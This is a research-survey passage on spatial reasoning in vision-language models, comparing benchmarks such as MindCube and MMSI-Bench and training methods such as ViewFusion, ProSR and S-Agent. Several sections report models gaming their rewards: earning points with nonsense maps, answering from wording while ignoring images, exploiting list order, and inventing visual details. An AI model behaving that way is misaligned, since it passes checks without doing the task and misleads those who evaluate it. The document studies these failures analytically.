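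Coarse language can't be the whole explanation. The number of blocks of each colour is as easy to write as a list of colours, yet models still got it wrong after thinking. They did about as well when the researchers asked about one colour at a time (33.2 percent of counts right) as when they asked for all the colours at once (32.5 percent). When the researchers laid the same blocks out as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's share of fully correct answers rose from 3.0 to 52.4 percent. Most of its trouble was therefore in reading the 3D picture, where some blocks hide others and the two views have to be combined. A trace could also record angles and distances as numbers, but that doesn't help if the model estimates them wrongly.

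### Text in place of looking

As a reasoning trace grows, the model has more of its own text to continue from and may describe what such scenes usually contain instead of what the picture shows. To test this, Kancheti and colleagues added an answer option, "Cannot determine from the image", to the questions about their grey images. This option was always correct.

One question asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, but the picture was plain grey. ViGoRL, a thinking model trained to point to positions in the picture, still wrote that the cave was at the bottom and the trees were higher up, gave pixel coordinates for both, and answered "below".

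Asking for written steps made such inventions more common in all three models tested both ways. The table shows how often each model correctly chose "Cannot determine".

| Questions | Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 sets | Direct | 76.4 | 85.5 | 68.1 |
| All 13 sets | With steps | 43.4 | 32.7 | 50.6 |
| MindCube | Direct | 69.6 | 88.5 | 13.6 |
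| MindCube | With steps | 32.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| MMSI-Bench | Direct | 72.3 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| MMSI-Bench | With steps | 39.0 | 18.4 | 48.1 |

The effect also appears on both multi-view sets. Thinking models did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering directly, with averages ranging from 5.6 percent for GThinker to 47.7 percent for VL-Rethinker.

This is strong evidence that asking for an explanation encourages models to invent visual details, but weaker evidence about how often they do so when they have a real picture. When asked for steps, LLaVA-1.6-7B chose "Cannot determine" 53 points less often, but its accuracy with real images fell by only 1.2 points. InternVL3-8B chose it 17 points less often and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. If invention were the main cause of errors with real images, LLaVA-1.6-7B should have lost the most accuracy, because its inventions increased the most, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B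 lost more, at 3.0 points.

Kancheti and colleagues suggest that short traces may help models avoid this problem. In their example, both models answered correctly, but GPT-5-mini used about 350 characters while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking used about 3,600, reconsidering twice and going through the options twice. Most of GPT-5-mini's reasoning may be hidden, so the length of its visible trace is a poor measure of how much it reasoned.

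### Several traces with the same error

Another way to use more reasoning is to sample several traces and take a majority vote. If a model has a probability p of being right on a two-option question, and five samples are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases in which three, four or all five samples are right. With p = 0.6, they are 0.3456, 0.2592 and 0.0778, which add up to about 68 percent. With p = 0.4, they are 0.2304, 0.0768 and 0.0102, or about 32 percent. Voting makes a model that is usually right more accurate and a model that is usually wrong less accurate.

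With more than two options, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The table assumes ties are broken at random.

| Question | One sample | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, right 60 percent of the time | 60 | 68 |
| Two options, right 40 percent of the time | 40 | 32 |
| Four options, right 40 percent of the time, errors spread evenly | 40 | 51 |
| Four options, right 40 percent of the time, every error on the same option | 40 | 32 |

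Voting across sampled reasoning traces works well against random slips but poorly when the samples share a mistake, as they often do with geometric errors. Every sample starts from the same encoded images. If the model turns the second camera the wrong way in most traces, most of them will end with the same wrong direction, which good test questions include as an option.

The samples may also be far from independent. If a model repeats the same answer to each question every time and is right on 40 percent of the questions, voting leaves its score at 40 percent. The results of Yeh and colleagues look more like this case than like independent samples. For GPT-4o, self-consistency produced roughly the same gain as the general step-by-step instruction, so the vote itself seems to have added little.

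### When more reasoning helps

Several studies found clear benefits from written reasoning. *TOPVIEWRS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini on maps of rooms seen from directly above. Telling the models to locate the objects before answering raised accuracy on spatial reasoning questions by an average of 5.8 points. A map from above already puts everything in one frame, so the model doesn't have to match objects across views or work out where a second camera stood. GPT-4V still scored 26.7 percent on realistic maps, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but Gemini rose from 31.6 to 40.0 percent.

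The exception in that study was counting rooms on realistic maps, where GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 25.6 percent with written steps. The percentages fit a set of just 43 questions, but the drop is too large to be noise. Nearly all the correct answers were one or two, so the model could do well by guessing when it answered directly. When it tried to locate and count the rooms instead, it often miscounted. A lower score with written steps can therefore result from the model using the picture more, as well as from using it less.

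Larger thinking budgets also helped in *PerceptionComp* (2026), a test of complex video questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate as its budget rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The questions combine several conditions about identity, timing and relationships, and more tokens let the model keep track of them. BedBench ran the same kind of test and found that accuracy fell on volume estimation and projection matching. The results probably differ because the video questions require a long chain of fairly easy observations, while BedBench's block tasks depend on a few hard ones.

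The closest test of reasoning effort in frontier models is *3DCodeBench* (2026), in which models write code that builds a 3D object. Raising effort from minimal to high changed the results of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than five points. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained about 19 points in how often its code ran, mostly because it had time to correct wrong software commands. This suggests that extra effort soon adds little for strong models, but correcting a command is very different from matching two views.

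The strongest argument that longer reasoning helps is that the newest models, which can reason at length, score far higher than older ones, as GPT-6 does on MMSI-Bench and Claude Opus 5.5 does in SpaceAct. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from reasoning, because newer models also have better vision and more training. In 2025, GPT-4.5, which answers without a long hidden reasoning trace, came within about two points of GPT-5 on MMSI-Bench.

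The amount of text a model writes is also a poor guide to its success in SpaceAct. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 26,300 tokens per turn and had the highest score. GPT-6 Astra came second with the fewest tokens per task of any model, while the lowest-scoring model, Step 5 Preview, used about eight times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Failure itself explains part of that difference, because a stuck model keeps going until it runs out of turns. Even so, Shi and colleagues conclude that using more tokens is not enough to produce good solutions.

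Comparisons between models that all write long traces also suggest that content matters more than length. Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to align the views before it reasons about the question. It scored 35.4 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The models' training data also differ, so the order of the steps may not fully explain the higher score.

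More reasoning is most useful when a model can read the necessary facts from the images, or receives them as text, but must still combine them. It can also help when a model has the right information but does not use it unprompted, as in the director task, where scores rose sharply once models had to state what the director could see. Even with the facts given as text, however, GPT-5 still made many mistakes on quarter turns that SpinBench described entirely in words. Extra effort helps little when the layout is known and the question is simple, since the frontier models in Dan's test were almost perfect with coordinates even at low reasoning effort.

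When the model has matched the wrong objects or misjudged how the camera turned, more reasoning steps help only if they check that specific assumption against both views. In the example room, the model would need to check where the chair is relative to the box in each picture. If it doesn't recheck the camera's direction, it can write ten times as much and still put the bin in the wrong place.

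## What improves the spatial model

More written reasoning mostly leaves a wrong layout in place, so researchers have tried to improve the layout itself. Some train a model to write the layout down before it answers, some train it on far more spatial questions, and others have separate software work out the geometry. Which approach should help depends on whether the model lacks a correct layout or has trouble using one. Experiments accompanying the MindCube test set separate these two problems.

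Yin and colleagues released *MindCube* in June 2025. The version published at the ICLR machine learning conference (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the main training results with revised ones.

### The MindCube questions

MindCube has 21,154 questions about 3,268 images, in three kinds of scene:

- Rotation (1,081 questions): the camera stays in one place and turns in steps of about 90 degrees.
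- Around (1,869 questions): the camera moves around a group of objects, so things that stand side by side in the front view hide one another in the side views.
- Among (18,204 questions): four views show a central object from four sides, each with something different behind it.

One Among question shows a white jar from four sides and asks what is to the left of the jar in the fourth image. The answer is a floral bed sheet, which appears behind the jar in the third image. Annotators recorded how the objects were arranged, and a program generated the questions from templates. The wording usually identifies the images as front, left, back and right views, which gives the model the approximate camera directions.

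On MindCube-Tiny, a sample of 1,050 questions, five people averaged 94.6 percent, and guessing gets about 33 percent. GPT-5 scored 93.3 percent on Rotation but only 34.2 percent on Among. It could evidently keep track of turns in place, but not of where objects were once the camera had also changed position.

### A cognitive map of the example room

Wang and colleagues use cognitive maps on a 10 × 10 grid. The square [0, 0] is at the top left, the first number increases to the right and the second increases downwards. With one square per metre and north at the top, a map of the example room looks like this:

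```
{
  "objects": [
    {"name": "box",   "position": [4, 4]},
    {"name": "plant", "position": [6, 4]},
    {"name": "lamp",  "position": [8, 4]},
    {"name": "chair", "position": [7, 1]},
    {"name": "bin",   "position": [8, 8]}
  ],
  "views": [
    {"name": "View 1", "position": [6, 8], "facing": "up"},
    {"name": "View 2", "position": [1, 4], "facing": "right"}
  ]
}
```

A plain map leaves out the list of views. The fuller map includes it, so it can be used to work out what is to the left of the box in View 2. The camera for that view faces right on the grid, so its left is towards the top, and the chair is the only object nearer the top of the grid than the box.

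### A correct map is not enough

Wang and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MindCube-Tiny without any extra training, changing only what the model received and what it had to write.

| Input | What the model writes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Answer | 37.8 |
| Views and one extra view between each pair | Answer | 37.9 |
| Views | Reasoning, answer | 40.5 |
| Views | Its own plain map, reasoning, answer | 41.3 |
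| Correct map | Answer | 32.0 |
| Correct map | Reasoning, answer | 41.4 |

Giving the 3B model a correct map did not bring its score close to that of people, so a missing map is not its only problem. When the model answered directly, its score fell to about the level of guessing. When it reasoned first, it scored 41.4 percent, getting only ten more questions right than when it reasoned without a map. Chance alone can move a score on 1,050 questions by about three points either way, so the correct map may have added nothing. The model has trouble finding the right camera on the map, working out which way is left from there and looking up what lies in that direction.

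It is unclear whether the model received the views along with the correct map. Yin and colleagues list both as input, while the later version lists only the map and the question, although its example prompt still mentions the images. The conclusion holds either way, because the map alone is enough to answer the questions.

A small model needs to learn both to build a layout and to use it. The frontier models in Dan's test were almost perfect once they had coordinates, so their main problem seems to be building the layout.

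### Measuring whether a map is right

Wang and colleagues check the maps that the model draws by reducing each pair of objects to a single direction. Let dx and dy be the differences in column and row from one object to the other. If |dx| is greater than |dy|, the relation is "right" or "left", depending on the sign of dx. Otherwise it is "down" or "up", depending on the sign of dy. A map is isomorphic to the correct one if every pair has the correct relation, allowing for rotation of the whole map. The isomorphic rate is the share of maps that meet this condition.

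Suppose a model places the box, plant, lamp and chair correctly but treats View 2 as facing south. It would then put the bin at [0, 8] instead of [8, 8], to the left of the plant and the lamp instead of below them. The other eight of the ten pairs of objects would keep their correct relations, but the map would still fail. The measure is more lenient about distance, so a map with the bin at [8, 9], a metre too far south, would pass.

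Before training, 7.4 percent of the model's plain maps and 0.1 percent of its maps with cameras passed. A chart in the ICLR version seems to show higher rates, about 17 and 11 percent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the great majority of maps were wrong.

The model scored almost the same with its own maps, most of which were wrong, as with correct ones (41.3 and 41.4 percent). If it had been basing its answers on the maps, the correct ones should have helped far more. The small gain over answering directly probably comes from writing out steps of some kind.

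### Training a model to draw a map and then reason

Wang and colleagues then trained the same model on correct examples (supervised fine-tuning). They built 10,000 reasoning chains and maps from the annotations and trained separate versions of the model to write different things before the answer. They then trained some versions further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt earned 5 points for a correct answer and 1 point for correct formatting.

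| What the model learns to write before the answer | Training | Right answers | Isomorphic maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Examples | 52.7 | – |
| Reasoning | Examples | 55.4 | – |
| Plain map | Examples | 54.3 | 45.5 |
| Plain map, reasoning | Examples | 57.8 | 35.3 |
| Map with cameras, reasoning | Examples | 54.3 | 15.3 |
| Map with cameras, reasoning | Reinforcement only | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning | Examples, then reinforcement | 59.1 | – |
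| Plain map, reasoning | Examples, then reinforcement | 61.3 | 35.3 |

The model scored highest at both stages when it drew a plain map and then reasoned, reaching 57.8 percent after training on examples and 61.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The June 2025 version of the paper reported 60.8 and 70.7 percent, but its training maps always listed the objects in a fixed spatial order, which the model could exploit without understanding the scene. The later version shuffles the objects. Shuffling lowered the isomorphic rate from 89.1 to 45.5 percent for the model trained to draw a plain map and answer directly, so much of its apparent skill at drawing maps had come from the order of the list.

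The map scores also help show whether training improved the traces or only the answers. Training on the examples raised the share of isomorphic maps from 7.4 percent to 35.3 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised answer accuracy by 3.5 points without making more of the maps correct. The version with the highest share of isomorphic maps, 45.5 percent, answered fewer questions correctly than the version that also reasoned.

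The model trained by reinforcement learning without examples is the clearest case of answers improving without the geometry improving. It got 52.5 percent of the questions right, but none of its maps passed. In one published output, its map contained only the jar and four cameras, all at position [265, 436] on a grid whose coordinates end at 9. The reward was based on the output's format and the final answer, so the model could earn it without producing an accurate map.

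### What the model learned from the wording

Even the gain from answer-only training, from 37.8 to 52.7 percent, may have little to do with the images. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues found that the answer-only model scored 51.7 percent with images and 50.7 percent without them. When they counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly for every rotation of the answer options, its score fell to 23.1 percent. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

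Wang and colleagues trained parts of a model separately to find where the difficulty lies. Training only the vision encoder left the score at 37.8 percent, while training only the language model raised it to 51.4 percent. They conclude that the pictures already supply enough information and that the bottleneck is in reasoning. But only the language model can learn patterns in the wording, so the same result would appear even if the training had taught no spatial reasoning.

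Cai and colleagues did not run this test on the versions that draw maps, so those may rely more on the images. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They removed the words that say which side each image shows, so the model had to work out the camera directions from the pictures. After training, the best score was 54.0 percent with a plain map and reasoning, and 52.8 percent with answers alone. The advantage of drawing maps shrank from 5.1 points to 1.2 points (about 13 questions).

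### Aligning the views before answering

Tao and colleagues' model, ViewFusion, first describes how the camera moved between the images and where the objects are relative to each other, instead of producing a map. Only then does it reason about the question and answer. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B and trained it on 18,000 examples with questions from MindCube's training set and another spatial dataset. Another language model had rewritten existing explanations into this format for the training examples.

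Reinforcement learning on 16,000 further questions followed. For each question, the model writes eight attempts, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the eight attempts

If a right answer earns 1 point and three of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375. The right attempts get an advantage of +0.625 and become more likely, and the wrong ones get −0.375 and become less likely. The full reward also includes points for the format and 0.2 points for a right answer between 320 and 512 tokens long.

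This reward does not depend on whether the trace describes the camera movement correctly. A trace that wrongly turns View 2 to the south and then reaches the correct answer, "south-east", through a second mistake would receive the same reward as a correct trace of suitable length. Tao and colleagues published examples of the improvement but did not check the traces claim by claim, so their evidence that the traces got better is weak.

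With ViewFusion, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 77.0 percent on MindCube, but only from 30.1 to 35.4 percent on the human-written questions of MMSI-Bench. ViewFusion scores 6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on MindCube and 10 points lower on MMSI-Bench. Most of the 40-point gain therefore seems specific to MindCube's scenes and question templates, which the model had trained on.

The table shows results on selected question types from MMSI-Bench. It includes a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning instead of the two-step format.

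| Question type | Qwen3-VL-4B | Free-form reasoning | ViewFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera–camera position | 30.1 | 37.6 | 46.2 |
| Camera motion | 21.6 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| Camera–region position | 39.8 | 49.4 | 53.0 |
| Object–region position | 29.4 | 28.2 | 21.2 |
| Measurement | 45.3 | 46.9 | 35.9 |
| Multi-step | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.2 |
| All questions | 30.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

The model gained most on questions about how the cameras relate to each other, which is what it learned to describe first. That suggests it became better at placing the cameras, even though the two-step format added only two points overall. Its performance fell on measurement and multi-step questions, so better camera placement did not improve its reasoning about everything else in the scene.

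*3ViewSense* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has the model use a single image to describe in writing how the scene would look from the front, the left and above, as in an engineering drawing. The model then answers from these descriptions. Most of the training questions ask how many blocks are in a stack or where objects stand. For the block-counting questions, a program kept only stacks whose three views determine the number of blocks.

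Before any training, Zhan and colleagues gave existing models a written description of the three views along with the picture. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's block-counting accuracy by more than 30 points. Gemini could use a layout it was given, unlike the 3B model with its correct map.

After training on these questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting blocks rose from 6.2 to 95.0 percent in new scenes of the same kind. On irregular piles from a different graphics engine, it rose from 21.2 to 38.7 percent at best. The model's reasoning traces shortened from about 10,200 tokens to under 400 on the standard stacks. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, although a program could have checked the three descriptions against the known scene.

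The model's score on MindCube-Tiny rose from 27.2 to 38.9 percent without any MindCube training, which suggests transfer, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Tao and colleagues measured the same starting model at 37.0 percent on MindCube, and from that baseline the improvement would be about two points.

A comparison with answer-only training is more useful. Zhan and colleagues trained a second version on the same questions without the reasoning. It did better on their own test, by 80.3 to 70.3 percent, but collapsed on questions from elsewhere:

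| Training | Own test | SPBench-SI | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.2 | 35.5 |
| Answers only | 80.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Three-view reasoning | 70.3 | 21.2 | 34.1 |

Scores of 1.3 and 7.2 percent are so far below chance that many answers were probably unusable. The three-view reasoning avoided such low scores, but the model did not beat the untrained model on either outside test until later reinforcement learning put it 3.2 and 1.6 points ahead.

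### Penalising reasoning that ignores the images

In ProSR, Li and colleagues change the reward and keep the order of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning had increased the model's reliance on wording. To counter this, they have the model answer every training question both with real images and with blank ones, then compare how its uncertainty changes over the two reasoning traces.

For each trace, they take the entropy at every token, stretch or shrink the sequence to a fixed length and scale the values so that they add up to 1. If the results are z for the real images and z′ for the blank ones, the similarity is

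s = 1 − ½ (|z₁ − z′₁| + |z₂ − z′₂| + …)

Two identical curves have a similarity s of 1. A penalty of (s − 0.4)/0.6, weighted by 0.1, applies only if both traces end in the same answer and s is above 0.4. At s = 0.7, the penalty is 0.5 before weighting and lowers the reward by 0.05 points, which is small compared with the 1 point for a right answer. Another penalty applies when uncertainty rises again towards the end of a trace.

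With both penalties, the model gave the same answer to real and blank images 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy with blank images fell from 53.5 to 32.1 percent, which is desirable here. Its score on MindCube-Tiny rose from 75.8 to 88.6 percent, although the training data again included MindCube questions. It also outscored the untrained model on three test sets that were not sources of the training data, by 7.5 points on ViewSpatial, 7.2 on 3DSRBench and 0.9 on EmbSpatial. Li and colleagues do not report a score on MMSI-Bench.

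ProSR offers more evidence about its traces than ViewFusion or 3ViewSense, but it measures whether the traces depend on the images, not whether they are correct. A trace can depend heavily on the images and still be wrong, for example in describing View 2 as facing south. Blank images are also easy to recognise, so the model may partly have learned to behave differently when given one. Replacing the real images with views of a different room would be a harder test.

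### Training on much more spatial data

Cai and colleagues collected about 8.5 million training questions for the SenseNova-SI family of models, without changing the models' design or reasoning format. More than half of the questions were new. Existing datasets had plenty of questions about sizes and simple relations but few about changes of viewpoint, so the researchers generated questions on matching objects between views, working out how the camera moved, and describing the scene from someone else's position.

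The best version, based on InternVL3-8B, improved from 41.5 to 85.7 percent on MindCube-Tiny and from 28.0 to 43.3 percent on MMSI-Bench. It does use the images, since its MindCube score falls to 52.5 percent without them. That is still far above guessing, and close to the 50.7 percent that the answer-only MindCube model gets without images. Evidently, a model can get about half of MindCube right from patterns in the wording alone.

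The table compares gains on MindCube-Tiny and MMSI-Bench for models whose training included MindCube questions.

| Model | MindCube, before | MindCube, after | MMSI-Bench, before | MMSI-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube answers only (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 37.6 | 51.7 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| ViewFusion (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 37.0 | 77.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 |
| SenseNova-SI (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 29.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 | 38.1 |
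| SenseNova-SI (InternVL3-8B) | 41.5 | 85.7 | 28.0 | 43.3 |

The last three models gained between 1.3 and 3.5 points on MMSI-Bench for every 10 points they gained on MindCube. A high MindCube score after training on MindCube is therefore a weak predictor of performance on human-written questions. The larger and more varied dataset transferred best, at least with InternVL3-8B.

Smaller experiments support the idea that some of these skills are general. Cai and colleagues trained a model only to judge camera rotation from photographs of cluttered tables, and it improved on MMSI-Bench questions about camera positions and object appearance. These questions look quite different from the training task, but both depend on recognising what two views share.

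The gains shrank as the amount of data grew, and Cai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level. Even the 43.3 percent on MMSI-Bench is well below the 71.0 percent that GPT-6 reaches without this training.

SenseNova-SI normally answers without a reasoning trace, so its gains are in its answers. Cai and colleagues found that adding written reasoning mostly lowered scores. They trained versions of InternVL3-8B on about 100,000 relative-direction examples each and tested them on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes. The version trained on answers alone scored 40.6 percent. The version trained to write MindCube-style cognitive maps as well scored 17.0 percent, with traces of about 3,900 tokens. A third version used the team's own more detailed maps, which track objects from frame to frame with precise coordinates, and scored 31.8 percent.

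This seems to contradict the finding that drawing a map helps, but differences between the tasks may explain it. A MindCube scene has at most a few views and a handful of objects, whereas a video requires a much longer map, with many more chances for a mistake. Cai and colleagues report that their long traces often contained inconsistencies and internal errors.

### Getting the geometry from tools

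Separate software can recover camera poses and depths, so the vision-language model does not have to infer them. Dai and colleagues built S-Agent around this division of work. Its vision-language model determines what information it needs and calls tools to get it. Some tools locate objects in each image, others estimate depth, camera poses and 3D coordinates, and a third group turns these results into counts, distances or directions. The model can keep calling tools until it has enough evidence to answer.

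A scene memory stores each object once, with the views in which it appears and the measurements taken so far. This addresses the matching errors that lead models to count one object twice or merge two different ones. In the example room, a good reconstruction would put the box from View 1 and the box from View 2 at the same coordinates, so they belong in one entry. It would put the bin 4.5 metres from the plant, so these need separate entries.

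S-Agent raised GPT-5.4's score on MMSI-Bench by 4.5 points without any training. Dai and colleagues also ran S-Agent with GPT-5.4 on training questions and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the records of its tool calls and reasoning. The resulting model, S-Agent-8B, scored 41.6 percent on MMSI-Bench, up from 31.1. SenseNova-SI's training raised the same starting model to only 38.1 percent. None of S-Agent's training questions came from the test sets, so this gain is better evidence of transfer to human-written questions than the large gains on MindCube.

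S-Agent's traces are easier to check than ordinary ones because they contain measurements, which a researcher could compare with the true scene. Dai and colleagues kept training records in which the tools ran properly and the final answer was right, but they did not check the measurements this way, so a record with two mistakes that cancel out could still get in. Even when the measurements are correct, models can make mistakes converting them between frames, as Gong and colleagues found.

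### Rendering a more useful view

A model can also avoid some of this conversion if it gets a picture in which the answer is visible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding*, do this with a system called Vantage, which works in four steps:

1. A 3D reconstruction network estimates the camera poses and turns the given views into a cloud of coloured points.
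2. The vision-language model analyses the question, picks one of the views as a starting point and decides what it would need to see.
3. It chooses one of 17 camera movements in a small, medium or large size. A turn to the right, for instance, can be 30, 60 or 90 degrees.
4. A program renders the points from the new position, and the model answers using the original views, the new picture, the camera relations in words and its own earlier analysis.

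Suppose the question is where the bin is relative to View 1's camera. The bin is outside that picture, so the model would normally have to locate it through View 2 and convert the result. With Vantage, it could request a 90-degree right turn from View 1. The camera would then face east from (0, −4), with the bin 2 metres straight ahead. The new picture can show the bin because View 2 captured its west side.

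The rendered view leaves the model less to work out for itself, since the reconstruction has already aligned the original views and the program has carried out the turn. The model also doesn't have to give exact camera coordinates, because it chooses from a list of movements. The rendered view adds no new information about the room, and any surface that none of the original cameras saw stays empty.

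Chen and colleagues tested Vantage with six vision-language models, from Qwen3-VL-4B to GPT-5.4, on 5,496 questions from six benchmarks, including MindCube-Tiny and the position and attribute questions from MMSI-Bench. Overall accuracy rose for all six models, by 8.2 points on average. Vantage involves no training, so the models cannot have learned the wording of the questions from it. This makes the gain easier to trust than a similar one after training on MindCube.

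The gain is in final answers and reflects the whole procedure, not just the new picture. The models also received the camera relations in words and took two extra steps to analyse the question, and either addition could help without any rendering. The method depends on an accurate reconstruction. If the software placed the second camera on the wrong side of the room, the new picture would show the bin in the wrong place and appear to give the model direct visual evidence for a false answer.
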